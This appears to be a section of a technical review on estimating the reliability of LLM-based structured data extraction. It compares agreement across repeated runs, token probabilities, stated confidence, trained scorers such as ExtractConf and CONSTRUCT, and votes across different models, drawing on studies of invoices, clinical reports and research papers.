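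Unanimous answers are more often wrong on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several sets of medical questions. On three of the sets, all eight agreed on 55–59% of questions, and 13.4–22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest set, MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on only 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An analyst who measures the error rate of unanimous values on clean invoices could therefore greatly underestimate the rate on faded ones.

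For fields that hold an estimate, statisticians split the error into a random part and a systematic part:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Repeated runs measure only how much a model's answers vary. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* asked three models five times each what percentage of each photograph showed burned skin. The gap between the highest and lowest answers for the same photograph was typically 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Claude Fable 5. The narrow spread shows that Fable 5 had little random error, but a model that overestimated every burn by ten percentage points could have the same spread.

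### Ambiguous instructions

If the instructions leave room for two readings, a model may choose the same one every time. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, extracted facts from 200 Slovak court descriptions of drink-driving and similar offences. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra twice at temperature 1 and compared the runs with each other and with reference answers prepared by people. These are the kappas for the seven fields with fixed categories:

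| Field | Between two runs | Between model and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle type | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Type of road | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Measuring method | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| License status | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Refused testing | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The model's answers agreed with each other more than with the reference on every field, and license status had one of the largest gaps. Many descriptions don't mention a missing or revoked license, so the instructions have to specify whether that means the driver had a valid one. If the model's default answer differs from the reference's, the model will repeat the same error even when it reads the description correctly.

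Knap and colleagues had already revised the instructions once, which raised the share of correct values from 28% to 66% for license status, from 40% to 92% for the substance used, and from 52% to 70% overall. They compared each version with its own reference answers, so part of the gain may come from better references. Accuracy on the reason for the police check did not improve. The human annotators also disagreed about that field, for example over whether erratic driving meant a traffic violation or suspected intoxication. Such cases may have no settled right answer until someone writes a rule.

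On the paper supplier's invoice, all five runs returned the due date as invoice_date, possibly because the schema doesn't define that field. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful prompt for financial documents. The prompt listed the issue date and the due date as separate fields and explained how the net, gross, tax and payable amounts differ.

Better definitions don't remove every confusion. In one of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported a document's print time as its issue date, with an average stated confidence of 94%. Jin and colleagues sampled each document five times and concluded that many extraction errors are systematic, so high agreement often reflects a repeatable mistake.

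### Unreadable sources

Many pipelines use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn a scan into text before passing it to the language model. If the OCR software reads a smudged 4,870.00 as 4,810.00, all five runs receive the wrong figure and may copy it, even though they are independent draws. Two of Romanov and colleagues' articles were available only as images, and OCR had corrupted the exponents in their figures.

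Kumar argues that extraction errors mostly come from the document, through unreadable print, ambiguous layouts and OCR noise, and that a model can be very confident when it transcribes noise. In support, a classifier using only OCR features predicted which extracted invoice fields were correct better than one using only the model's token probabilities (AUROC 0.896 against 0.880). This is weak evidence for the broader claim because the gap is small and the test covered only 267 fields.

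A vision-language model can skip the OCR step and read the page image directly, but it may replace what it can't read with plausible text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages of microfilmed records, mostly from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best model, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, got only 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page. Even so, vision-language models sometimes added text that was not on the page or substituted words that changed its meaning. Names and dates were especially prone to these errors because they are hard to infer from the rest of the sentence.

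The researchers instructed models that accepted a custom prompt not to correct or invent text and to mark unreadable passages. Some models still corrected spelling, though inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 changed the misspelled "avejas" but not "permamentes". Surya-OCR often read unclear Spanish words as English ones. This kind of bias comes from the model's training, so it probably pushes every run towards the same misreading.

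### Values that the document does not contain

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often required fields lead models to make up values. The test used social media posts that showed how many replies there were but none of their text. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction, so any specific description was an invention. The question stayed the same, and only the output format changed. These are the shares of outputs with invented content for five of the models:

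| Model | Free text | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields and no such option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always reported in free text that it had no evidence, but it invented an answer in all 40 trials when the schema had no option for reporting this. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. All nine open-weight models in the study invented content in at least 60% of trials even when they could have reported insufficient evidence, so allowing null helps only if the model uses it.

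Whether repetition exposes an invented value depends on how many values the model could plausibly invent. If a model makes up a ten-digit reference number at random, two runs will almost never match. If it has to choose from a short list of sentiments and picks "frustrated" 90% of the time, five runs will all pick it 59% of the time.

Models also invent answers most readily when they must choose from a short list. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that had no transcript. In all 20 trials, the model filled in the customer's sentiment, which had to come from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quote, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

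Lists with a minimum length create the same pressure. In an example from *Padding to k* (2026), an email contained one request, but the schema shown to the model required at least three. The open-weight models in the study tended to pad such lists with false entries. Most of the padding was text from the document, such as an email's sign-off, so checking that each entry appears in the source would not catch it. Comparing runs would also miss it if they padded the list with the same sentences. A minimum is harmless only when every document contains at least that many items.

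## How well agreement separates right fields from wrong ones

A pipeline can use agreement as a confidence score, which should be higher for values more likely to be right. On the paper supplier's invoice, the currency scores 1.0 because all five runs returned EUR, and the total scores 0.8. Self-consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues studied, also score 1.0, so the ranking can't be perfect. It can still be useful if most wrong values score lower than most right ones, and if no score that takes less computation separates them better.

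### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose the invoice schema has eight fields. The program runs the extraction five times, keeps the most common value for each field and uses its share of the runs as the score:

| Field | Score | Correct | Error rate if the pipeline accepts this score and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| vendor_name | 1.0 | yes | 20% |
| currency | 1.0 | yes | 20% |
| invoice_number | 1.0 | yes | 20% |
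| vat_number | 1.0 | yes | 20% |
| invoice_date | 1.0 | no | 20% |
| total_amount | 0.8 | yes | 17% |
| payment_reference | 0.6 | yes | 14% |
| payment_terms | 0.4 | no | 25% |

To calculate AUROC, the analyst pairs every right value with every wrong one, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the right value has the higher score and as ½ if the two tie. The payment terms score below all six right values, which gives 6 points. The invoice date ties with four right values and scores above the other two, which gives 2 points. The AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67.

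AURC is the average error rate among accepted values as the program works down the list, accepting one field, then two, and so on up to eight. In this list, the result depends on how the program orders the five tied fields. If the wrong date comes first, the AURC is 0.36, and if it comes fifth, the AURC is 0.09. The average over all orders is 0.19. A random ranking would average 0.25, the overall error rate. A perfect ranking would score 0.05 rather than 0, because the program eventually accepts the wrong values too. AURC therefore depends on how many values are wrong, so figures from different datasets are not comparable.

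Calibration is a separate property. A score is well calibrated if, for example, values that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups values with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's score and its accuracy, weighted by the group's size. Here the five values that score 1.0 are right only 80% of the time, and the ECE for the whole list is 0.25. Giving every field a score of 0.75 would bring the ECE to 0, but the scores could no longer rank the fields, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

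### Few levels and many ties

With five runs, the share of the most common value can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Kumar counts six levels, including zero, and blames this coarseness for the poor results of using agreement to decide which fields to automate. Pairwise agreement and entropy have a few more levels, but they also give every unanimous field the same score.

Ties at the highest score matter most. In the archive of 1,000 fields with 20 self-consistent errors, about 2% of the unanimous values are wrong. A company that needs an error rate below 1% can't get it by raising the threshold, because these values all have the maximum score of 1.0.

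*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports an extreme case from a test of hard science questions, with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, so its agreement was a better indicator of whether it was right.

Evidence from the source document can help distinguish some fields that have the same level of agreement. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a pipeline that labels extracted trial results High, Medium or Low. When all runs agree, the pipeline labels a result High only if the source clearly refers to the right group of patients and the model didn't have to derive the number. If matching the patient group took some deduction, the label is Medium.

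### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Two alternatives to agreement need only one extraction. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) defines the token score as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. If a total has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.83. The mean partly hides the middle token's low probability, even though that token could be the misread digit. The other score is stated confidence, the probability the model gives when asked how sure it is.

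Stated confidence also produces many ties. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 for 84% of its answers. These scores barely correlated with accuracy. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's accuracy better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.70.

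Many providers don't reveal token probabilities. Goh and Mueller could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their tests, and they note that Anthropic's models don't provide them either.

### Results on questions and on documents

Agreement has its best results on question answering. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with both alternatives on maths and factual questions in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, and agreement had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE throughout. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) also found support for agreement-based scores on eight datasets, three of which involved turning questions into database queries.

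Kumar and Jin and colleagues ran similar comparisons on business documents, with five samples per extraction. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Agreement | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan: Llama-3-8B, grade-school maths | 0.891 | 0.694 | 0.636 |
| Nan: Llama-3-8B, factual questions | 0.745 | 0.520 | 0.613 |
| Nan: GPT-4o, grade-school maths | 0.824 | – | 0.663 |
| Nan: GPT-4o, factual questions | 0.693 | – | 0.641 |
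| Kumar: GPT-4o, real invoices | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.692 |
| Jin: Qwen3.6-27B, real invoices | 0.728 | – | 0.736 |
| Jin: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, real invoices | 0.660 | – | 0.702 |
| Jin: Qwen3.6-27B, synthetic invoices | 0.605 | – | 0.614 |
| Jin: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, synthetic invoices | 0.544 | – | 0.597 |
| Jin: Qwen3.6-27B, advertising orders | 0.629 | – | 0.597 |
| Jin: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, advertising orders | 0.560 | – | 0.550 |

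The table leaves out Nan and colleagues' harder maths test, because they report identical stated-confidence results for both models, which suggests a copying error.

On documents, agreement separated right fields from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did. Jin and colleagues present this as evidence that five calls did no better than one. However, their appendix describes the stated confidence as an average over the same five samples, so stated confidence from a single call might have done worse.

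The mix of self-consistent and stochastic errors could explain much of the range in the table. The two 1,000-field archives used earlier to illustrate the unanimity rule have the same single-run error rate, but most errors are self-consistent in the first and stochastic in the second. If the program scores each field's most common value by its share of five runs, the AUROC is 0.54 for the first archive and 0.87 for the second.

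A score with a modest AUROC can be useless when the error limit is strict. Jin and colleagues calculated how many fields a pipeline could accept with at most 10% of them wrong. Using agreement as the score, it could accept at most 0.4% of fields on any dataset. Between 36% and 48% of the extracted values were wrong, and the unanimous ones all have the same score, so a pipeline has to accept or reject them together. If more than 10% of them are wrong, it can accept almost nothing.

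### ExtractConf: two readings and a trained score

Kumar, of the software company Perfios, built ExtractConf to score extracted fields without resampling. It runs GPT-4o on each document twice, with prompts that tend to fail in different ways.

The first reading, called Hunter, starts from the schema and looks for a value for each field, and it tends to return made-up values for fields that are absent or ambiguous. The second, Mapper, starts from the document and lists the most prominent values for the target fields, and it tends to miss values that are hard to see. If both readings return the same due date, the value is probably on the page. If only Hunter returns one, the value is more doubtful, even if Hunter's token probabilities are high.

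ExtractConf turns the two readings into 40 features. They include:

- token probabilities from both readings, including the lowest in each output and not just the mean
- how confidently the OCR software read the text around the value
- whether the two readings returned the same value
- how far apart on the page the readings located it, and how sharp the image is there
- the type of field, such as a date or a number

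A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled examples how to combine these features into one score.

Kumar took 1,339 fields from DocILE, a collection of real invoices, and used 1,072 for training and 267 for testing. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the test fields wrong. For the agreement baseline, he ran Hunter five times at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. These are the main results:

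| Score | AUROC | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 | 0.163 |
| Agreement of five runs | 0.744 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Trained on token signals only | 0.880 | 0.076 | 0.180 |
| Trained on OCR signals only | 0.896 | 0.079 | 0.197 |
| Trained on agreement between the two readings only | 0.828 | 0.102 | 0.207 |
| Trained on everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.065 | 0.184 |
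| ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.043 | 0.199 |
| ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.044 | 0.034 |

Agreement was the best of the three untrained scores, and it was better calibrated than ExtractConf before recalibration. But ExtractConf ranked the fields far better and needed two model calls instead of five.

The comparison favors ExtractConf because its classifier learned from 1,072 labelled fields and the baselines learned from none. Training on token signals alone raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, most of the way to 0.928. That version also used more detailed token signals and the field type, so the gain doesn't come from the labels alone. Kumar didn't train a classifier on the agreement of the five runs, though training might have improved that method in the same way. Adding Mapper to everything else raised the AUROC by only 0.017.

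The test set is also small, with about 71 wrong values. Assuming the fields are independent, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.06 for agreement's AUROC and 0.03 for ExtractConf's. Agreement's lead over token probabilities could therefore be due to chance, but ExtractConf's lead over agreement is too large to be.

Two of the headline figures can't be right as stated. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy when the pipeline accepts the top 80% of fields. That is about 214 fields, of which at most 196 could be right, so accuracy can't exceed 92%. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which may be narrower. The AURC of 0.043 is also too low. With 26.6% of values wrong, a perfect ranking would score 0.039, and a ranking with an AUROC of 0.928 can't score below about 0.056. ExtractConf would still beat agreement's 0.138 with a score of 0.056, but by less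 than Kumar reports.

### Trained scores on new documents

ExtractConf, a classifier trained on invoices, did fairly well on 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.858. Such a classifier may not work on other types of documents.

Another system had more trouble with unfamiliar forms. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence score for values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted, using 75,469 labelled fields and the internal states of a small vision-language model that locates each value on the page. The AUROC was 0.940 on new documents from the same collections, but it fell to 0.611 and 0.783 on two unfamiliar kinds of form, about the range of untrained agreement in the tests on documents.

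A few labels can partly fix this problem. VERDICT also scores whether it has found the right place on the page. After further training on about 120 labelled fields from each new collection, the AUROC of that score rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one collection and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. A team can compute agreement without labels but still needs some to find out how far to trust it.

### CONSTRUCT: five checks of one output

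Goh and Mueller's CONSTRUCT takes a single finished record and asks a model to look for errors in it. The checking model receives the original prompt, the document, the schema and the record. Five calls run in parallel, each with a different prompt:

| Checking prompt | Score for each field | Score for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Argue why the record might be wrong, then rate it | none | 0–100 |
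| Rate each field with a number | 0–100 | harmonic mean of the field scores |
| Rate each field in words | five grades, from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0) | harmonic mean of the field scores |
| List inaccurate fields, then rate the record | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | 0–100 |
| Weigh the evidence for each field, list doubtful ones, then rate the record | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | 0–10 |

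The program converts all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A field's final score is the average of its four scores, and a record's is the average of its five scores. Suppose the checks rate the supplier's invoice date 0.30 and "Uncertain" (0.25), and one of the last two prompts lists the field while the other doesn't. The final score is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.39. The field would stand out for review, although all five extraction runs agreed on it.

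One low-scoring field lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If three fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.17. The harmonic mean therefore suits a record that counts as wrong if any field is wrong.

Goh and Mueller found many errors in the answer keys of existing datasets. One key listed the date of an exam as someone's date of birth. They therefore tested CONSTRUCT on two public datasets they had corrected, one of financial news and one of personal information, and two they had created, one of insurance claims and one of data tables. Five models from OpenAI and Google produced the records. On the personal-information dataset, which has 56 fields, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but got every field right in only 46% of records.

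GPT-4.1 mini did all the checking, even for records from stronger models. For whole records, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on every dataset and for every model. For single fields, it consistently beat both rival checking methods, one that rated all fields in a single call and one that made a separate call for each field. Mean token probability worked well for some models and poorly for others. Removing any one of the five prompts lowered the AUROC by 3.2–5.7%, and adding a sixth raised it by less than 1%.

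The experiments did not include resampling as a baseline, so they don't show whether checking a record five times finds more errors than extracting it five times, which would take a similar number of calls.

The rival checking prompts were also rather weak. They came from a general method for judging chatbot answers and listed qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity for the model to consider. CONSTRUCT's prompts tell the model to look strictly for errors, so better wording may explain part of its lead.

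Both authors work at Cleanlab, which sells the method as part of its Trustworthy Language Model. In a company article, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) advertise "25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives, using the same datasets and baselines. The code and datasets are public, so others can add the missing comparison.

### When resampling is worth its price

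Five runs cost about five times as much as one. This expense is easiest to justify when the provider hides token probabilities, the team has no labelled fields for training a classifier, and most errors vary randomly between runs. In Romanov and colleagues' test on scientific articles, about 60% of the errors in a typical run were in items that the model got right in other runs, so repeated runs could expose many of them. If most errors come from unclear field definitions or bad scans, the money would be better spent on checking prompts or OCR signals.

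Agreement is also useful as one signal among several. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026) extracted 52 measurements from each of 1,100 heart-scan reports. They scored each value on how close it was to the normal range, how stable it was over three runs at temperature 0.3, and how well it fitted formulas that link the measurements, then averaged the three scores. One formula uses two volumes in the same report to calculate the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

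None of this required labelled examples. The researchers then checked 100 values that scored below 0.7 and 100 that scored above. They found that 42% of the low-scoring values were wrong, compared with 1% of the high-scoring ones. They didn't test the stability score separately, so its contribution is unclear.

Their stability formula would need changing for invoices because it measures the relative size of a difference. If two runs returned 4,870 and a third returned 4,810, the stability score would be 0.99, while an exact comparison would give a pairwise agreement of 0.33.

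The formula checks carry over more easily. A program can test whether the net amount plus tax equals the total, which could expose a misread total even if every run repeated it. A similar rule can check dates, since the supplier's invoice allows 30 days for payment. If the schema also had a due_date field, both date fields would contain 2 April, and a rule that they must be 30 days apart would catch the error that all five runs made.

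## Changing the prompt or the model between runs

If the model processed the paper supplier's invoice five more times, it would probably make the same mistake each time, entering the due date, 2 April, as the invoice date. Another run can expose this kind of error only if it can fail in a different way, so developers sometimes change the prompt or the model between runs.

The benefit depends on how often the changed run repeats the original's mistakes. The archive of 1,000 fields used earlier has 20 fields that the original setup always gets wrong. If the changed run returns the same wrong value on each of these with probability c, comparing the two runs leaves 20 × c of the errors undetected on average. With plain repetition, c is 1 and all 20 remain. If c is 0.5, about 10 remain.

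The changed run also makes its own mistakes. If it is wrong on 5% of the 940 fields that the original always gets right, it will raise 47 false alarms while exposing 10 errors. Raising the temperature changes the least between runs, and switching to another company's model changes the most.

### Raising the temperature

As with the smudged digit, a higher temperature exposes an error only if the model already gives the right value a reasonable chance.

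A higher temperature also causes errors in values that the model reads well. Suppose a total has four digits, and at temperature 1 the model gives the correct digit a 98% chance at each position and one wrong digit the other 2%. All four digits are correct 92% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds for each digit fall from 49:1 to 7:1, and all four are correct only 59% of the time. A reviewer would then see many disagreements over legible totals.

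### Reordering fields and document sections

Earlier fields influence later ones. If the due date comes first in the schema, the model will have already written 2 April when it reaches invoice_date, which may make it more likely to choose the other date there. Field order also mattered in older extraction systems. *Adaptive Ordered Information Extraction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that learned which item to extract next. The system beat both fixed and random orders on every dataset tested.

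The order of the input matters too. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) measured how strongly irrelevant but misleading passages distracted models. The effect was 36–44% when the passage came at the beginning or end of the input and 28–34% when it came in the middle. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) shuffled conflicting passages and found that whichever came first had the most influence. For one type of conflict, the first passage accounted for 59% of the influence on a small Llama model's answer and the second for 29%. If a contract states one payment period in its main text and another in an appendix, swapping the two parts could change the answer and reveal the conflict.

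Reordering the input can also expose missing list items. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave models lists of records to rearrange into nested JSON. Records in the first fifth of the input went missing 4.3 times as often as the rest with one model and 2.9 times as often with another. The input order was random, so the difference was due to the records' position, not their content. Two runs with different orders would tend to drop different records, and comparing the outputs would reveal the gaps.

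But shuffling also causes errors. On one layout in the same study, Qwen3.5-9B got all 24 outputs completely right when the input followed the order of the output, and none when it was in random order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested fifteen models on finding the most common label in a set of items. Accuracy varied widely with the order of the items, and telling the models to check every item did not reliably help. Invoices are also harder to shuffle than lists of records, because moving a date away from its label may remove the only clue to what the date means.

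### Rewording the instructions

Rewording the prompt is more likely to expose the invoice-date error than changing the temperature, because new wording can change how a model interprets a field. Even a field's name works as an instruction. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains that the name influences the value because the model writes the name first. One run could use invoice_date and another issue_date, with a program storing both answers in the same column. If the answers differ, the original name may be ambiguous. Kumar's ExtractConf varies the task itself between its two readings.

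Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how much a prompt's wording affects what models extract from hospital discharge summaries. Murin used three prompts for the same fields: a prose description of the task, a request for supporting quotations first, and a questionnaire. Each model chose the main reason for each admission from 47 categories. Switching between two prompts changed GPT-5.4's choice on about 12% of notes and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano's choice on 26–32%. The temperature was 0, so random sampling did not cause these differences.

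The summaries also had 17 fields that took "yes", "no" or "not documented". Only 1.9% of the disagreements between prompts on these fields were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" (the note rules something out) and "not documented" (the note doesn't mention it). When Murin merged these last two values, the median kappa between prompts rose from 0.68 to 0.91 for GPT-5.4. A pipeline that only needs to know whether a patient had a condition could merge them before comparing runs, which would avoid most of the false alarms.

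A new prompt may also be worse. Romanov and colleagues asked seven models to write their own prompts for extracting data from scientific articles, and every model extracted less accurately with its own prompt than with an expert's. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Accuracy fell most for the measurement method field, by 27.5 percentage points on average, probably because the expert's prompt explained that field in more detail. A developer who rewords a prompt to get variety should keep such explanations in every version.

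### Another model from the same company

Switching to another size of the same model usually requires little new code, but it can produce far more disagreement than rewording the prompt. In Murin's test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano chose different main reasons for admission on 46–48% of notes, even with identical prompts, so a pipeline that sent every such disagreement to a person would save little work.

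Many of these disagreements may reflect differences in how specific the models' labels are. The smaller model put 44% of its category labels in catch-all groups such as "other", compared with 26% for the larger one. Murin had no answer key, so the test doesn't show which model was right more often.

Related models can also repeat each other's errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined the answers of 17 vision-language models to questions about images. Five of the models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong because related models made the same error. Over all questions, a weighted vote of the 17 models scored 86.70%, barely above the best single model's 86.29%.

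### Models from different companies

Different models usually disagree more than repeated runs of one model. In a test on crash reports, *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) found consistency above 0.96 for every model across its own runs, and above 0.90 for most pairs of different models. The extra disagreements may be errors, but they may also come from ambiguity in the document. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro on materials-science papers, notes that some sources support more than one valid reading. The two models agreed most on values stated directly in the text and less on values read from figures.

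The best-known use of several companies' models is a majority vote. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, extracted 18 variables from each of 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis, or 540 values in all. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini once each and accepted a value if at least two of the three matched. These are the numbers of deviations from a reference that the clinical team had agreed on, for five of the variables and in total:

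| Variable | Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | o3-mini | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last brain scan | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Other medication | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Current immunotherapy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Previous immunotherapies | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Walking aid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| All 18 variables | 58 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

The vote produced 36 deviations (6.7% of values), compared with 52 (9.6%) for the best single model. The researchers excluded the only three values without a majority, but the vote would still have had fewer deviations if all three had counted as errors. On five variables, however, the vote did worse than the best of the three models. For example, two weaker models could outvote o3-mini on previous immunotherapies.

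The team reviewed the 36 deviations and judged eight to be real errors, or about 1.5% of all values. The rest were small differences or defensible readings of vague text. Neurologists who did the same extraction made 22 deviations, of which 11 were real errors. The team didn't review the single models' deviations, so nobody knows how many real errors the vote removed. The team had also refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, so it might do less well on new ones.

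The three models often deviated from the reference on the same values. The vote was wrong on 36 values. If the models had erred independently, at their actual error rates on each variable, at least two would have been wrong on about 28 values, and the vote would have been wrong only where two of the wrong values matched. Many of the shared deviations probably occurred where a passage was vague and the models' shared interpretation differed from the one in the reference.

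Poser and colleagues did not test a vote among three runs of a single model, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from voting and how much from using different models. Voting alone could remove some random errors, especially at the temperature of 0.7 that they used where possible.

Romanov and colleagues did make this comparison on a simpler task. Seven models checked ten papers on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory, against 23 yes-or-no reporting criteria. Two human reviewers did the same, and the researchers scored the models where the reviewers agreed:

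| Method | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| One model, five runs | 89.2% |
| Three different models, one run each | 92.1% |
| Five different models, one run each | 93.3% |

Three different models did better than five runs of one model, with fewer calls. Each model used a prompt it had written itself, so some of the gain may come from the different prompts. The test covered only ten papers, and results for yes-or-no answers are weak evidence about fields such as dates and amounts.

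### Errors that two models share

The orthopaedic study *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* shows how much a second model can leave undetected. In it, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per paper. A surgical resident graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect:

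| | Gemini correct | Gemini partially correct | Gemini incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 correct | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 partially correct | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2's answers were not fully correct on 56 of the 384 fields. Gemini's answers were also not fully correct on 45 of those 56 (80%), compared with 15% of all fields. Gemini therefore gave a fully correct alternative for only 11 of the 56.

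The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but its counts add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. The grading was strict, and an answer could lose full marks for leaving out a range or a percentage. If two imperfect answers differed from each other, a comparison would still flag the field.

*From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) found that many apparent disagreements between models were differences in wording. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each made one pass over 67 registered trials of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. When naming the target area of the brain, pairs of models returned the same text only 48.6% of the time. One might write "M1" and another "primary motor cortex" for the same area. With such synonyms merged, agreement rose to 93.9% on the same trials and was 97.0% over all 67. The models matched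 an expert's answers 95.5% of the time.

Some disagreements between models reflected real errors. OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the expert on the length of each session in all 19 trials that could be compared, while Llama 4 Maverick often gave different figures. Comparing models from different companies would have flagged Llama's errors.

It would not have flagged the most serious error. One trial included deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes, but all four models classified the trial as non-invasive, though each quoted the sentence that mentioned the surgical treatment. Young and colleagues had only one invasive trial in their data, so the test can't show how common this kind of shared error is.

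### How often different models are wrong together

Larger measurements come mostly from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

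Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This is a problem for extraction because a developer would usually choose the most accurate models available. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

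Tests of other tasks also found that models from different companies share many errors:

- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and open-weight ones, it was only 0.07.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.
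- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The 0.07 figure is a reason to pair a leading commercial model with an open-weight one, but the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, so they would also cause more false alarms. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if every pair of models has the same correlation between its errors, the group's error rate can level off above zero as more models are added, at a limit set by the correlation.

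These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, because the two studies used different measures. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can correct many errors and still tend to choose the same wrong answer when it fails. For a pipeline, the relevant figure is c, which includes both effects.

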